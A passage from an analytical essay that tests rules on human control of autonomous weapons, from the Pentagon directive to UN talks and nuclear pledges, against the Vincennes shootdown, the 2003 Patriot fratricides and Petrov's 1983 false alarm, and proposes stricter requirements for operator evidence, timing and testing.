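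Patriot would not have met most of these requirements. Tests had shown that it misclassified tracks, and the Army had not trained crews to expect this. According to Hawley's account of the F-18 case, the tactical director switched on the firing function without knowing it, and the system fired before he meant it to.

It is less clear whether rules on human control would have caught the failures on the Vincennes. Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly, but the large screens did not show it, and the range gate on the identification unit stayed over the airfield after the aircraft had left. A reviewer could have objected to both problems or decided that trained sailors knew how to cope with them.

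So the directive would have caught at least the Patriot failures if someone had enforced it. Senior Pentagon officials enforce it mainly by reviewing a weapon before its formal development and again before its use. But the directive exempts from this review supervised systems that defend staffed bases and ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. These include Aegis and, in most of its uses, Patriot. Such weapons go through ordinary procurement instead, the process that had already let Patriot's known faults through.

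Officials can also waive a required review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping these waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. Under a law for the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

A survey about a separate set of Pentagon guidelines, on AI, suggests that developers may follow rules loosely when nobody enforces them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the survey, in which Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, questioned officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered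 only ten of more than 300 projects.

### The revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Patriot in automatic mode would arguably have met this definition, since its operators watched a screen and could abort a missile in flight. The definition does not mention how much time operators need or how they would know something was wrong.

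Congress has considered more detailed rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists what a Senate committee added to its draft of the annual defence bill in June. Some of the requirements can be compared with the two American cases:

| Senate committee's requirement | Vincennes | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon | Met | Met |
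| They can intervene or stop it | Met: nothing fired without Rogers or his deputy | Met: crews could abort an interceptor |
| They can take manual control | Met | Probably met by semi-automatic mode |
| They receive adequate monitoring data | Doubtful: altitude appeared only on small readouts | Doubtful: a soldier had to press a tab to see a target's speed |
| The system records how it selected the target | Partly met: the computers did not record what the crew said | Met on paper, but the recorders in the F-18 case did not work |

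The first three requirements concern formal powers, which the crews had. Whether the fourth would have helped depends on how strictly one reads "adequate". The committee also wanted a central record of failures and near misses. This might have helped more in the Patriot case than any of the other requirements, because units in Kuwait could have learned from it about the false tracks in Jordan. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails in the bill.

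The House version was less detailed but covered more kinds of system. It would require guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions to use force, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

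A rule that broad could cover a modern version of Petrov's station, where the danger came from a false warning. It would also suit the Vincennes case, where the critical error was misidentifying the aircraft, before anyone had to decide whether to fire. But it would have to cover what people tell each other as well as what the software recommends, because a petty officer labeled the aircraft an F-14.

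### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs. In 2023 its expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon may attack and how long, where and on what scale it operates, and train its operators. By 2025 the group's working draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American term "appropriate", this wording lets each country decide how much control to require.

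The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but a five-day conference in Geneva that November ended without agreement to negotiate one. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the convention works by consensus and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will continue talks until 2028.

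Even if the draft were binding, it probably would not have addressed most of what went wrong in the three cases. It covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which excludes the Vincennes and Serpukhov-15. It would apply to Patriot in automatic mode, but not to the Tornado shootdown if the crew had to authorise the shot.

Where the draft did apply, its limit on types of target would have given little protection. Commanders had in effect already limited Patriot to missiles, but the computer classified two friendly aircraft, or one aircraft and a false track, as missiles, so the shots appeared to respect the limit. Limits on time and area are more promising because they don't depend on the system classifying targets correctly. For example, commanders could have banned automatic fire along the routes home while friendly aircraft were returning, though this would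 have left a gap in the defense against any real missile that arrived then.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have said that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

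Serpukhov-15 would have complied with the agreement between Biden and Xi, because Soviet satellites and computers could raise an alarm but only people could order a launch. The American wording is broader because it includes "informing" the decision, which was Petrov's job. Under a strict reading, the Soviet arrangement might have violated the American wording when the computer reported several launches and alerted higher commands by itself. Under a looser reading it complied, since officers at those commands would still have judged the warning before the leaders acted on it.

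A duty commander who confirmed every alarm would satisfy the promise of human control as well as Petrov did. The promise doesn't require the commander to know the satellites' weaknesses or his superiors to wait for radar confirmation. During the American false alarms of June 1980, people were in the loop at every stage and still sent bomber crews to start their engines.

The Senate committee's bill would turn part of the promise into law. It would bar AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to Liang, it does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It also seems not to cover attack warnings.

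These promises are still worth having, because a machine that could launch by itself would remove every later chance to notice a mistake. But they are meant to keep a human in the decision, and the danger in 1983 was that a human would believe a false report.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which is meant to exclude an operator who is present but has no real control. Bode and Watts's conditions for it concern the operator. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more general account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a decision process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. Someone acting under a compulsion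 lacks this kind of control, because a good reason to act differently would not change what they did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of people and to the relevant facts. If there is a good reason not to fire, such as the presence of an airliner, the system should tend not to fire.
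2. **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who helped design or use it. This person has to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may fairly hold him responsible for its effects.

"System" here includes the people as well as the machines, so tracking is close to the test for an effective veto, applied to the whole arrangement and not just to the person who holds the veto. A weapon might fail even with an attentive person at the controls, and it might pass without a last-second veto if its designers and commanders had made it respond to the right facts.

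The Vincennes case fails the tracking condition. The aircraft's climb and civil code were strong reasons not to fire, and both were in the ship's computers, but they had no effect on what the ship did. The tracing condition is easier to satisfy, because Rogers knew broadly what Aegis could do and that he would answer for the result.

Patriot also fails on tracking, since its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. Whether it fails on tracing depends on whose understanding counts. The crews did not understand how the computer went wrong, but officials who had seen the test results could have. Serpukhov-15 does better on both. The satellites registered sunlight as missiles, but Petrov's knowledge of them made the station as a whole respond to the difference, at least for a massive attack.

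This account therefore separates the cases better than any of the official rules. One of its weaknesses, however, is that the tracking condition does not rank people's reasons when they conflict. Rogers had good reason both to protect his crew and to spare airliners. A ship that fired at every doubtful aircraft would respond to the first reason and neglect the second, so somebody still has to decide how much risk to airliners is acceptable to protect a ship.

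The tracing condition is also too easy to meet if being "in a position to understand" is enough. An official who could have read a test report might count, even if he never opened it and had no authority over the crews. In the Patriot cases, the people who knew about the fault were not the ones who could stop a shot. Tracing would identify someone to blame without ensuring that those who could stop a shot knew about the fault.

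### Control before the last second

Some critics think the debate focuses too much on the operator. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces choose targets, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that military control is spread over a long process. Commanders set aims, lawyers and analysts examine targets, and planners pick weapons before anyone fires. A pilot who releases a guided bomb at coordinates others chose may never see the target, yet armed forces would not say the bombing was out of control. The American reading of "appropriate levels of human judgment" rests on much the same idea.

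A last-second veto can also protect the organisation more than the target, because the operator can take the blame for a system he barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Army board's proposal to reprimand the tactical director in the F-18 case fits this description well.

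The shootdowns support much of this argument, because the best chances to save the Tornado and the airliner came before either aircraft appeared on a screen.

But decisions made in advance depend on how well designers and commanders predict what will happen. The designers of the Soviet satellites did not foresee the glare that probably caused the false alarm, and the first people able to notice the mistake were Petrov and his crew, at the end of the process. Senior officials can also approve every proposal without examining it. This is no better than an operator approving every shot, and it is much harder to excuse because the officials have weeks to think.

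It makes sense to put most of the control in design and command when a weapon must act within seconds, and to keep a late veto when someone has the time and information to use it. A rule should not let an armed force count a veto as a safeguard when no one has that time and information, because this gives designers and commanders a reason to be less careful.

### What a better rule would specify

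A rule could first require the armed force to name the independent evidence the operator will have. On the Vincennes, this could have been contact with the air traffic controllers who were talking to the airliner. For Petrov, it would have been a satellite with a different view, which the Soviet Union added the next year. If the armed force can't name any, it should not be allowed to list the operator as a check on identification. It would then have to justify the weapon by the weapon's own error rate, or restrict where and when the weapon may fire.

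The rule would also need to require exercises that compare how long a crew takes to consult the evidence with how long a real attack would leave them. An average would be misleading, because crews need the check most when they are busy. Rogers nominally had about four minutes but spent most of them dealing with gunboats and a jammed gun.

For every setting, the operator's instructions should state what the weapon will do if nobody acts and which orders change that. The wording of each such order should make its effect obvious. This would have ruled out an order to make the launchers "ready" that in fact started a launch. These changes would take almost no effort, and no rule described above explicitly requires them, though the directive's requirement for clear procedures comes close.

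Crews could still approve everything under a rule that covered all of this, so the rule should also require tests of how often they overrule the system. The tests must mix wrong and right proposed shots so that crews cannot guess which is which. If crews face 20 of each and stop 14 of the wrong shots and 4 of the right ones, they are 3.5 times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one. That ratio would exceed the threshold of 2.25 in the earlier invented example, but not the 4.5 calculated for the 2003 war.

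Twenty trials of each kind are also too few. A crew that stops 4 of 20 correct shots could have a true rate from about 6% to 44%. With 40 of 200, the range narrows to between 15% and 26%. A single pass mark for all weapons would not work, because the ratio a crew needs depends on how common real threats are. Commanders should therefore have to state how common they assume real threats to be, and repeat the calculation when the war changes. Army evaluators would also need the authority to demand better training after a bad result, which Hawley found they lacked.

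Finally, the rule would have to protect operators who refuse to fire. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information Rogers had been given, and Rogers kept his career. The Navy reprimanded the captain of the Stark, who had held his fire, although largely for failing to get his ship's defences ready. Petrov was right but received a reprimand over paperwork. A fairer rule would apply the same standard to operators who hold fire as to those who shoot, based on what they knew and whether they used the time they had to check. It could not protect them from the missile if they were wrong, so an operator under attack would still have a strong reason to fire.
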